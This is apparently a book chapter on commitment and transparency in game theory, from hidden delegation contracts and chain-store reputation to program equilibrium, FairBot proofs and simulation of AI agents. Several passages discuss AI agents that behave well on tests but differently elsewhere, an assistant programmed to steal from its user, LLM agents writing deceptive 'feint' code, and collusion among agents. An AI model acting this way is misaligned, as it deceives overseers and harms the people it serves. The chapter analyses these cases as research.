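An owner who hires an eager manager has the same problem as Bagwell's leader. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that hidden contracts generally fail as commitments because the game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with or without them. A rival can't respond to terms it doesn't see, so each owner wants a manager who maximises profit, and the rival expects one. In the two-firm market, both owners therefore avoid the losses that visibly eager managers would cause.

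Katz assumed that some contract is known to solve the owner's ordinary problems of motivating the manager and sharing risk, and that the owner and manager have the same preferences over income and effort, but noted that these conditions typically fail. When they do, the terms the owner needs for these purposes may also commit the manager, because a rival can work out that the contract must contain them.

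Hidden contracts can also work when one side moves first. In an example from *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002), a proposer can make a low offer, which gives him $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. On her own, she would accept either offer, so he makes the low one. But she can hire a delegate whom she pays only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one. The proposer sees the delegate but not the contract.

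If the proposer thinks the responder's delegate is tough, he makes the high offer, and the delegate accepts it. The responder has no reason to secretly soften the delegate's contract, because softer terms would matter only if the offer were low. By contrast, an eager manager produces too much in every period, so her owner would gain by secretly changing her incentives.

The proposer could also suspect that the delegate is soft. If he thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance of this, he makes the low offer, and the responder is better off without a delegate. Koçkesen and Ok find this suspicion unreasonable, because no responder would pay a delegate to accept an offer she could have accepted herself. A proposer who follows this reasoning can infer the delegate's contract from the hiring alone. The responder will then hire a delegate as long as doing so costs her less than $4.

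People may not reason this way. In an experiment in *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), responders whose delegates had hidden contracts got a smaller share because proposers expected the delegates to accept tougher offers. Koçkesen and Ok point out that these responders couldn't choose to play for themselves, so having a delegate revealed nothing about the contract. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) found that the benefit of hidden delegation depends on whether the delegate gets incentives or instructions, whether the situation repeats, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

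Theory allows many more outcomes when both sides can sign hidden contracts. Koçkesen (2007) showed in *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* that the players can then reach any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game that gives each of them more than the minimum they can guarantee themselves.

### Contracts that can be rewritten in secret

If the proposer ignores the delegate and makes a low offer, the responder and her delegate will both want to change the contract, because accepting brings in $1 they can share and rejecting brings in nothing. A proposer who foresees this will make the low offer. So even if everyone saw the original contract, the commitment fails if the contract can be secretly rewritten for free and the responder knows what the delegate knows. If rewriting costs the responder more than $1, the commitment can survive, because she would lose money by changing the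 contract.

The commitment can also survive if the responder can't see which offer the proposer made. *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) analyses a version in which the low offer is worth 1 to the responder's side and the high offer 2. The delegate collects this money and must hand over 2 if he accepts an offer and 0.5 if he rejects it. He rejects a low offer because he would lose 1 by accepting it and only 0.5 by rejecting it. If the offer is high, he breaks even by accepting.

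A delegate facing a low offer would like to hand over less than 2 for accepting. But a delegate who has received a high offer could make the same request and keep the difference. Because the responder can't tell the two cases apart, she can reasonably refuse, and the threat to reject low offers stands.

It doesn't always do so. Gerratana and Koçkesen change the game so that two players have to choose the same plan, but each prefers a different one. The second mover wants her delegate to insist on her plan even if the first mover has already chosen the other. Under the original contract, the delegate would then pay her 2. But once the first mover has chosen the other plan, the delegate can offer her 2.5 to let him follow it. He loses 1.5 instead of 2, and she gains by accepting, whatever the first mover has done. She therefore has no reason to doubt the offer, unlike in the bargaining game,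 where the delegate had to ask for a concession that might have been a trick. The first mover foresees that she will accept and chooses the plan he prefers.

### An incumbent that might enjoy fighting

An agent can gain more from other people's doubts about its preferences than from a commitment they can see. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of its markets, one after another. Suppose the store earns 2 in a market if the entrant stays out, 0 if it tolerates the entrant, and −1 if it fights the entrant with a price war. An entrant gains 0.5 if the store tolerates it and loses 0.5 if the store fights.

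If everyone knows these payoffs, the store won't fight in the last market, because it has no later entrant to discourage. A fight in the second-to-last market would therefore achieve nothing either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Every entrant comes in and the store earns nothing. Selten called this a paradox, because entrants who had watched several price wars would surely hesitate.

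Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) showed that a little doubt about the store's preferences is enough to make entrants hesitate. Suppose entrants think there is a small probability p that the store enjoys fighting and will always fight, and each entrant stays out if the probability of a fight is above 1/2. An ordinary store wouldn't fight the last entrant, so that entrant stays out only if p is above 1/2. In the round before, an ordinary store fights just often enough for a fight to raise the last entrant's estimate to 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the total probability of a fight in that round is then 2p, so the entrant stays out if p is above 1/4. Each earlier round halves the threshold again, and with n rounds left it is (1/2)ⁿ.

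If p is 1 in 1,000, it exceeds the threshold when at least ten rounds remain, because (1/2)¹⁰ is 1 in 1,024. In a series of 100 markets, the first 91 entrants therefore stay out, and an ordinary store earns 182 from those markets, whereas it would earn nothing if its preferences were visible. Even if p were one in a million, entrants would stay out until about twenty rounds remained.

With nine rounds left, an entrant comes in. The store fights with a total probability of about 26%, and if it does, the next entrant's estimate rises to 1 in 256. If it gives in, everyone learns it is ordinary and all later entrants come in. An ordinary store breaks even on average over these nine rounds.

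The store keeps its advantage only if entrants don't find out its type in some other way. In *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, Dilmé and Kolb (2025) add news about the store's type at the end of each period. A long future makes a reputation for toughness more valuable, but it also gives entrants more time to learn from the news that a store is ordinary. They found that entrants still stay out at the start of a long enough series if the news isn't too informative, or equivalently if fighting isn't too expensive. Otherwise, an entrant who starts with a low enough estimate of the chance that the store is tough enters at once, however long the series.

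The reason the store might be tough also matters. An ordinary store could have committed itself in advance, for instance by hiring a manager whom it rewards for fighting. Adolph and Wolfstetter assume that entrants think this is possible but see the store's plan with slight noise. An ordinary store without a commitment would imitate the committed one until the last planned fight. The entrant facing that fight would have learned nothing and would come in, so the committed store would do better to leave that fight out of its plan. The same reasoning applies to the fight before it, and so on until none is left. In their model, every entrant comes in and meets no resistance. They exclude commitments to randomise, which might preserve some of the advantage, as in Bagwell's game. The argument doesn't apply to a store that truly enjoys fighting, because it doesn't want to drop any of the fights.

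### How much a reputation is worth

Kreps and Wilson analysed one plausible equilibrium of a game with a known last round. In 1989 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a result that holds in every Nash equilibrium of a game with no known last round, where a long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play only once. If the opponents think there is any chance that the player is a type that always takes a certain action, a patient enough player can earn almost as much as it would by visibly committing to that action.

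For example, an entrant challenges the chain store only if it thinks the probability of a fight is at most 1/2. If the store then fights, Bayes' rule at least doubles the estimated probability that it is the type that always fights. An estimate that starts at 1 in 1,000 can double at most nine times without exceeding 1, so a store that always fights will meet at most nine entrants, however long the game lasts.

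In the worst case these nine come first. If the store multiplies payoffs by δ for each round it has to wait, its average payoff per round is then at least

2δ⁹ − (1 − δ⁹).

This is about 1.74 if δ is 0.99 and 1.97 if δ is 0.999, compared with 2 if entrants never entered. The guarantee requires opponents who care only about the current round. An entrant that also plays later rounds could keep entering at a loss to show that price wars won't deter it.

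### When both sides are hard to read

Kreps and Wilson also considered a single entrant with many chances to enter, in a market where neither the entrant nor the store is sure of the other's payoffs. Each side then has a reputation to protect, and both may keep fighting in the hope that the other will give up first. They can end up in a price war even if both are almost certain at the outset to lose money in the short run.

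Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) found the same danger in bargaining. Suppose two parties are dividing 100, and each has a 1% chance of being a stubborn type that will never accept less than 60. An ordinary party can pretend to be stubborn, or give in and take 40. A delayed deal loses value at a rate of 10% a week.

An ordinary party will keep waiting only if the possible gain makes up for the delay. Waiting a week loses it about 4 of the 40 it could have now, and it gains 20 if the other side gives in, so each side must give in at a rate of about 20% a week. As time passes without a concession, each becomes more convinced that the other is really stubborn, and after 23 weeks any ordinary party has given in.

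Each ordinary party expects 40 from this contest, the same as it would get by conceding at once. If two equally patient parties could see each other's preferences, they would immediately split the 100 evenly. Each therefore expects 10 less when preferences are hidden, even though both are almost certainly willing to compromise. If the stubborn types demanded 80 instead of 60, each ordinary party would expect only 20.

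A party that seems more likely to be stubborn does much better. Suppose the chance is 10% for A and still 1% for B, and both stubborn types demand 60. B now gives in at the start with 90% probability, because otherwise A would convince B of its stubbornness long before B could convince A. An ordinary A expects to get 58 and an ordinary B 40. Each side therefore wants the other to doubt its willingness to compromise, but neither gains an advantage when both create equal doubt.

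The loss is smaller if the parties can choose from many possible demands. Abreu and Gul showed that with a wide enough range of stubborn types to imitate, delay disappears as stubbornness becomes very unlikely, and the parties divide the money as they would if both were known to be ordinary.

### Ambiguity and the madman argument

States sometimes try to deter each other by being unpredictable, which can mean hiding their preferences or leaving their actions to chance. An agent can leave its actions to chance and still be open about its policy. Suppose the leader in the game at the start of this section visibly commits to a coin toss weighted slightly towards S, and the follower knows the odds but not the result. The follower does best to choose S, and the leader earns almost 5.5, more than he would by visibly committing to S. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to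 mixed strategies*, proved that a leader who can commit to such odds never does worse than in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

A state that wants to restrain two others can benefit from leaving it unclear whether it would fight. For decades the United States has avoided a clear promise to defend Taiwan, partly to deter China from attacking without encouraging Taiwan to declare independence. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 if the protector stayed out and lose 30 if it intervened. The attacker holds back if it thinks intervention is more than 25% likely. Suppose the protected state would gain 10 from a provocative step if the protector intervened and lose 15 otherwise. The protected state holds back if it thinks intervention is less than 60% likely. If both put the likelihood between 25% and 60%, both hold back, whereas a firm promise would restrain only the attacker and a firm refusal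 only the protected state.

Ambiguity makes it easier for an attacker to underestimate the risk and attack anyway. In Fearon's account of July 1914, Britain may have given its stronger warning too late because Germany had hidden its own intentions. Fuhrmann and Sechser find that formal alliances with nuclear powers seem to deter attacks. This also favours clear promises, though it isn't a direct comparison with ambiguous ones.

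The "madman" argument goes further and holds that a leader gains by seeming irrational, because others will then believe threats that a sensible leader would never carry out. This works only if giving in still seems safer than resisting. Suppose a state would lose 10 by conceding and 30 if attacked. If the leader attacks half of those who resist and nobody who concedes, the state expects to lose 15 by resisting, so it concedes. But if the chance that he attacks even after a concession is more than one in six, the state does better to resist. The chain store's reputation doesn't have this problem. Entrants are unsure what the store wants, but the type they fear predictably fights everyone who enters and leaves everyone else alone.

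According to his aide H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to end the war, and he called this his madman theory. In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the alert level of American nuclear forces, hoping the Soviet Union would be alarmed and press North Vietnam to settle. No settlement followed, and the United States fought on until 1973.

In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), the political scientist Roseanne McManus used news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness. She found that such a reputation weakened general deterrence, meaning a state's ability to avoid challenges in the first place. During a crisis, it sometimes hurt too, but could help under certain conditions. Leaders who seem mad may also differ from others in ways that attract challenges, so the pattern doesn't prove that the reputation caused them. Still, it gives little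 support to the idea that states can generally deter rivals by seeming irrational.

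## Agents that can read each other's programs

A contract that the other side can't see, or that its owner can secretly rewrite, is a weak commitment. A computer program avoids both problems if others can read its source code and know that it is the code that will run. Readable code can also make cooperation possible where visible preferences alone don't. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two agents that care only about their own earnings defect even if they can see each other's preferences. But if each agent leaves the choice to a program that reads the other's program, each program can cooperate or defect depending on what the other will do, so an agent that switches to a defecting program may lose the other's cooperation.

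### Programs that recognise their copies

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which two players each submit a program, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program.

The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

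CliqueBot is fragile, however. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that CliqueBot would defect on a copy of itself with an extra comment in the code, even though comments don't affect what a program does. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it.

Readable code can also support outcomes that are worse than the ordinary equilibrium, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. In the earlier market, where the price is 12 minus total output, suppose each firm's program makes 5.5 units if the other program is an exact copy and otherwise makes 12, which drives the price to zero. Each firm earns 5.5 instead of the usual 16, but a firm that switched programs would earn nothing. If the programs instead made 3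 units when facing a copy, each firm would earn 18. Both pairs of programs are equilibria, and reading code doesn't help the firms choose between them.

### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program could run the other program to see what it does. But if both programs try this, the first simulates the second simulating the first, without end. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no other program can exploit it.

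When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version that gives up after checking all proofs up to a certain length. Two copies of it both cooperate if the length limit is high enough, but when the researchers asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two copies would do, about 95% guessed that the searches would fail and both would defect.

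A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 explains why two FairBots cooperate. Suppose a formal system of arithmetic can prove that a certain statement is true if it has a proof. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. The system can prove from their code that if this statement has a proof, both will find it and cooperate. The statement therefore has a proof, so they find it and cooperate.

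The theorem avoids an endless circle by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate." Suppose it has a proof. The programs can then prove the sentence and also prove that it has a proof. From these they can prove that both will cooperate, so they do. So if the sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is the sentence itself, so this reasoning proves it, and the programs therefore cooperate.

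Unlike CliqueBots, two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. But each must be able to prove what the other will do, using a proof within its length limit, so a FairBot may still defect against a cooperative program whose code is badly tangled. A cooperator therefore benefits from having code that other programs can easily analyze.

The same logic can also prevent cooperation. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. If two copies play each other with a high limit on proof length, each proves that the other will defect, so both defect, even though the program seems more generous than FairBot. With a limit of ten characters, they would find no proof and cooperate. Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations about to reveal their inner workings should first adopt FairBot's policy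 of cooperating once they know the other side will.

When FairBot meets the more generous program, FairBot defects and the other cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved this in 2026, settling a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in one program's code produces the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

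FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, earning 3 when it could have earned 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

Even specialists can misjudge such programs. Critch and colleagues describe one that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect", and they thought it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against everyone if the limit on proof length is high enough. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the program will defect also proves the statement the program is searching for. The program therefore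 defects if there is a proof that it will. Because this fact can itself be proved, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the FairBot result a proof of concept. A program that tried every possible proof in alphabetical order would take far too long to find a useful one. Critch and colleagues reply that a program could try the known proof of mutual cooperation first and finish almost at once.

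### When programs see each other only partly

Duclaux and colleagues modeled partial transparency by giving each program a belief about the other program instead of the other program's code. They proved that these beliefs make no difference if players can change what their programs do without changing what others see.

Suppose one player's program cooperates because of what it sees of the other player's program. If the other player can switch to a program that looks the same but defects, the first program will still cooperate, so the other player does better by switching. If both players can always replace their program with one that looks the same but takes any action they choose, the only equilibrium outcomes without randomising are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that both players defect.

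Knowing which company built an agent, for example, doesn't help if the company's cooperative and uncooperative agents look alike. Testing has a similar weakness, because a player could submit a program that behaves well on every test and differently elsewhere. Testing therefore deters bad behaviour only if the program can't distinguish tests from real encounters.

Duclaux and colleagues measured how much transparency is needed for cooperation, using a library of eight programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, and two others are FairBot and a more generous counterpart. The remaining four simulate how the program they face treats simpler programs. A program scores 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

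In the first simulations, the programs could see each other fully. Each of 1,000 populations started with a random mix of programs, and successful programs became more common. All the populations reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. FairBot survived in every population, usually alongside the unconditional cooperator and a program that copies how its partner treats unconditional cooperators.

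They then varied transparency, defined as the share of the uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, so a transparency of 1/3 is equivalent to the answer to one question. They also varied the programs' caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if it assigns a probability of at least 80% to the other program being one it would cooperate with. Behavioural signals make it hard to distinguish programs that act alike, while syntactic signals make it hard to distinguish programs with similar code. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

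| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling. At caution levels of 0.8 and 0.9, behavioural signals supported cooperation at lower transparency than syntactic signals did, but the reverse was true when programs were less cautious.

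These thresholds apply to a very small library, in which a cooperative population has to withstand only eight programs. By contrast, Dekel and colleagues tested cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma against newcomers with any possible preferences, and found it stable only when preferences were fully visible. Under full transparency, adding two programs to the library that each cooperate with everyone except one chosen target reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%.

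The thresholds also depend on an open question in logic. Some programs' choices depend on whether one program can prove, within its length limit, that another's equally long search will fail. Nobody knows how long such a proof has to be, and the figures above assume it exceeds the limit. If it fits, full cooperation still appears at high transparency. But at higher levels of caution, full cooperation also appears in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between, so there is no single threshold.

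Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation to represent collusion in these experiments, because cooperation among AI agents can also harm the people they serve.

### Knowing only how similar the other agent is

Oesterheld and colleagues showed that agents can cooperate even if each sees only one number measuring how different they are. In their example, two players in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma each give their agent a threshold. Each agent sees the difference between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, and cooperates if this total is no higher than its own threshold.

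If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and each player gets 3. Suppose one player lowers her threshold to 0.9. Her agent now defects 20% of the time, which gains her 0.2. But the other agent sees a larger difference and defects 10% of the time, which loses her 0.3. She ends up with 2.9, so she does better by leaving the threshold at 1.

Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about the earlier case of near-copies, but they can agree about this one. Changing the threshold changes what the other agent sees and does, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason to keep the threshold at 1.

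With a suitable measure of difference, a signal that takes only two values can support every outcome that full transparency can. More natural measures support fewer outcomes, which makes it easier for players to settle on one. In the example, players who cooperate at all must choose equal thresholds, so neither can demand a better deal. But players can still get stuck in mutual defection, because an agent with a threshold of 0 or below always defects.

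A similarity signal is also more practical for neural networks, which can't easily take another network of their own size as input. When Oesterheld and colleagues started with random networks and trained each to respond best to the other, the networks usually learned to defect. Networks first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents then reached partly cooperative equilibria. The signal has to be credible. It might come from a mediator or from evidence that both agents share a code base.

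### Paying to simulate the other agent

If only one agent can simulate the other, there is no endless regress. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes Alice, who has $100,000 and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant is honest, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. But Bobble could program it to steal her money and all the profit, $150,000 in total, and Alice declines because she expects this.

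Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant to find out what it will do, and the assistant can't tell whether it is in a simulation. Complete honesty is still not an equilibrium, because Alice would then stop paying for simulations and Bobble could steal safely. In the cooperative equilibrium, Bobble makes the assistant dishonest 7% of the time. Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it. On average she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. There is still an equilibrium in which she declines without simulating.

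If a simulation cost $1,000, Alice would still run it five times in six, because she must check that often to leave Bobble no better off being dishonest. But Bobble would now be dishonest only 1% of the time, and Alice would gain $23,750. Simulation would be too expensive to help at any price above $20,000.

Simulation works less well if the assistant can make random choices that Alice can't predict, a possibility that *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) examines. She would then learn from a simulation only how likely the assistant is to steal, and she would trust it if that probability were below 20%. If she always simulated, Bobble could set the probability just below 20% and leave her with almost no gain to cover the $7,000.

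In other games, simulation hurts at least one player. In a zero-sum game, only the simulator can benefit. In the next game, only the simulated player benefits. The table gives the simulator's payoff first.

| Simulator's choice | Other player chooses left | Other player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player always earns 1 more by choosing left, so the simulator chooses down and gets 2. But if he knows that she will simulate his choice and respond to it, he can choose right. Her best response is then up, which gives her 1 and him 2. She has the same problem as the firm that could see how much its rival had already produced.

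Simulation can leave both players worse off if cooperation depends on privacy. For example, suppose Bob can store valuable data with Alice under one of ten passwords. Each gets 2 if she leaves the data alone. If she guesses the password, she gets 3 and he loses 5, while a wrong guess gives both nothing. A random guess would get her only 0.3 on average, so she leaves the data alone and he can safely store it. If she could simulate Bob for free, she would learn the password, so he would keep his data to himself and both would get nothing. Kovařík and colleagues also describe games in which the best outcome requires simulation to be neither free nor too expensive to use.

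### Language models that read and write code

Language models can read code without running it or proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested this ability on 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84% when every name in the code was replaced with meaningless text, so it didn't need labels such as "Tit for Tat".

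Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one. Some agents simply maximised their score, some did so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some had instructions to deceive when it helped.

All three types generally did best against the cooperative agents, which lost a little to the others. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. They were the only type that often wrote feints (code meant mainly to mislead a reader), so readable code can still be misleading.

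These results are only weak evidence that reading code makes cooperation possible. The programs examined each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents moved towards simple programs that copied their opponent's last action, which can sustain cooperation over repeated rounds without reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also estimated which types of agent would spread if successful ones became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over. In a game where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the pure score maximisers always took over.

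Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use language models to write agents' programs. The model reads the other agent's code, writes a program in response, and repeatedly revises it using the resulting payoffs and tests of whether the code works. The method solved several coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together. These tasks mainly require coordination, so success in them is weak evidence that readable code can overcome a temptation to defect.

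Language models can also find the kind of proof that FairBot needs. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of computer-checked proofs behind Duclaux and colleagues' results in about two months. The proofs establish the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible pairings among 12 programs, and the other nine depend on the open question about proof length. An agent could attach such a proof to its code, and others would only have to check it. But these programs are only a few lines long, and Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that they are very different from the neural networks that real agents use.

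## Ways to reveal preferences without being exploited

An agent that opens its code to prove it will cooperate may also reveal the highest price its owner would pay. To be transparent without losing the surplus, the agent has to control how much others learn or what they can do with that information.

### Proving only a range

In the earlier example, a buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a seller names a final price. The buyer gains 1/8 on average if she hides her valuation and nothing if the seller sees it exactly. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, showed that she can do better than either by proving only which range contains her valuation. The ranges are 1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/8 to 1/4, and so on.

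The seller's best price is then the bottom of the range. If the buyer proves that her valuation is between 1/4 and 1/2, asking 0.25 earns him 0.25 for certain. Asking 0.3 would lose one sale in five and earn him 0.24 on average. Every buyer therefore gets the object, at an average price of

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + … = 1/3.

The buyer's average gain rises from 1/8 to 1/6, and the seller's rises from 1/4 to 1/3. The new gains add up to 1/2, the average valuation. Buyers with valuations above 1/2 still pay 1/2, so the buyers' increase goes to those with lower valuations, who previously bought nothing.

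This arrangement doesn't unravel, because no buyer can lower her price by proving more about her valuation. The buyer at the bottom of each range already pays exactly what the object is worth to her, and anyone higher in the range would pay more if she proved her exact valuation.

A buyer facing a single seller gains from disclosure only if she can prove partial information about her valuation. Ali and colleagues found that a buyer who can only prove her exact valuation or stay silent never does better than one who can prove nothing. Buyers whose valuations are above the price for silent buyers will stay silent, so the silent group always includes the buyers with the highest valuations, and the seller never charges that group less than 1/2.

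If sellers compete, all-or-nothing proof is enough. Suppose two shops with no costs stand at the ends of a two-mile street. A buyer needs one item and dislikes each mile of travel as much as paying 1. If the shops don't know where she lives, each charges 2. A buyer who lives 0.2 miles from one shop can prove her address to the other shop only. The distant shop cuts its price to 0 to attract her. The nearby shop infers from her silence that she lives close by, but it has to compete with a price of 0, so it charges 1. A buyer who lives exactly halfway proves her address to both shops and gets the item free.

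These gains depend on how sellers interpret the evidence. With a single seller, if a buyer proves an unfamiliar range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, and the seller assumes the buyer's valuation is at the top of it, the seller will charge 0.6. Even when buyers can prove ranges, there is an equilibrium in which they all reveal their exact valuations and gain nothing. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds the same risk in a broader class of situations. An agent that chooses what to prove can do about as well as if an intermediary controlled the information on its behalf, but in some equilibria it does worse than an agent with no evidence. Buyers may therefore need a platform that decides which ranges to use and certifies them without passing on the underlying data.

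### Disclosure with conditions

A buyer could also reveal everything, but only to a seller who has committed not to exploit the information. In the game of sealed offers, where the buyer's valuation v and the seller's valuation c are both hidden, the parties realise at most 84% of the possible gains. Suppose instead that each party submits a program that can read the other program and prove its own side's valuation. Each program discloses that valuation only if the other will do the same and will then trade at the midpoint between c and v whenever v exceeds c. Otherwise it reveals nothing and does not trade.

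If both parties submit this program, they make every worthwhile trade. A seller's program that would charge the buyer her full valuation fails the second condition, so it never receives that valuation. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply, because neither party can lie about its valuation.

The program's refusal to trade with anyone who opts out is important because it gets everyone to take part. A buyer with valuation v expects to gain v²/4 from trading at the midpoint and (v − 1/4)²/2 from the linear equilibrium of the sealed-offer game. With a valuation of 1, she would get 0.25 from the midpoint and 0.28 from sealed offers. If opting out led to sealed offers on the usual terms, buyers with valuations above about 0.85 would opt out.

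In 2022, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton analyzed a game in which each player has private information and submits a device whose disclosures and actions can both depend on the other players' devices. They proved that equilibria can achieve any feasible outcome, including fully efficient ones, as long as each player, whatever its private information, gets at least what it could secure if the others punished it for opting out. The result requires that players can prove their private information, read each other's devices and rely on those devices to run as written.

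Proof is the hardest of these requirements to meet. A program can prove what limit its owner gave it, but not that the owner wouldn't pay more. Conditional disclosure also doesn't settle how to divide the surplus. If the buyer's program requires 60% of it and the seller's program requires half, they won't trade even though both are willing to disclose.

### Intermediaries that forget

A buyer and seller could instead give their information to a mediator, who can keep the seller from learning the most the buyer would pay. Both must trust the mediator not to leak or exploit what they disclose, and even then mediation can't secure every worthwhile trade.

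Hardware can replace some of the trust needed to reveal preferences safely. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that runs a program without letting even the machine's owner read or alter it. Outsiders can check cryptographically which program is running. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) proposes using such environments to let AI agents commit to forgetting. An agent would inspect the other side's information inside the environment, which would delete that information if no deal followed.

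Agents that can forget could solve a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. The buyer of an idea wants to examine it before paying, but once she has, she no longer needs to pay. An agent could examine the idea and then either pay for it or forget it. Matthew Stephenson and colleagues proposed "NDAI agreements" in 2025 to let inventors and investors make deals this way. In their model, an inventor can safely reveal an entire invention if it isn't too valuable for the secure computing environment to protect, and can reveal part of a more valuable one. Schlegel and Sun suggest that rival states could also inspect each other's forces and negotiate using what they found, without learning how to attack. That would remove one of the reasons for war that Fearon identified, as long as the inspectors really forgot what they saw.

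Forgetting can hurt the party whose information is forgotten. In another of their examples, a customer visits a shop on two days and values its product at the same amount, between 0 and 1, on both. A seller who remembers her charges 0.3 on the first day. On the second day he charges 0.6 if she bought and 0.3 if she didn't, so she buys on the first day only if her valuation is at least 0.6. He earns 0.45 on average. If he visibly forgets her, he can charge 0.5 on both days and earn 0.5 on average. But the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, because he no longer has to offer her a low price to get her to reveal how much she values the product.

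Anyone who uses a sealed environment has to trust the chip's maker and the program inside, and trust that no copies exist elsewhere. Researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by measuring how long operations take and which parts of memory a program uses. The terms of a deal can also reveal information that the environment deletes. If the program splits the surplus evenly and sets a price of 80, a seller whose own limit is 60 can work out that the buyer's was 100. The hardware also cannot verify that a person typed in their true limit.

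### Threats against known values

An agent that reveals what it fears gives others a way to coerce it. Suppose a rival could take any of ten hostile actions against a shop, but only one would seriously harm the owner. If the rival has to guess which one, it will usually threaten something the owner can ignore. Once it knows, it can threaten the harmful action, and if it also knows how much harm that action would do, it can demand almost that much in return for not taking it.

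A surrogate goal is a harmless target that an agent visibly comes to care about, so that others can threaten it instead of what the agent's owner values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's web page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

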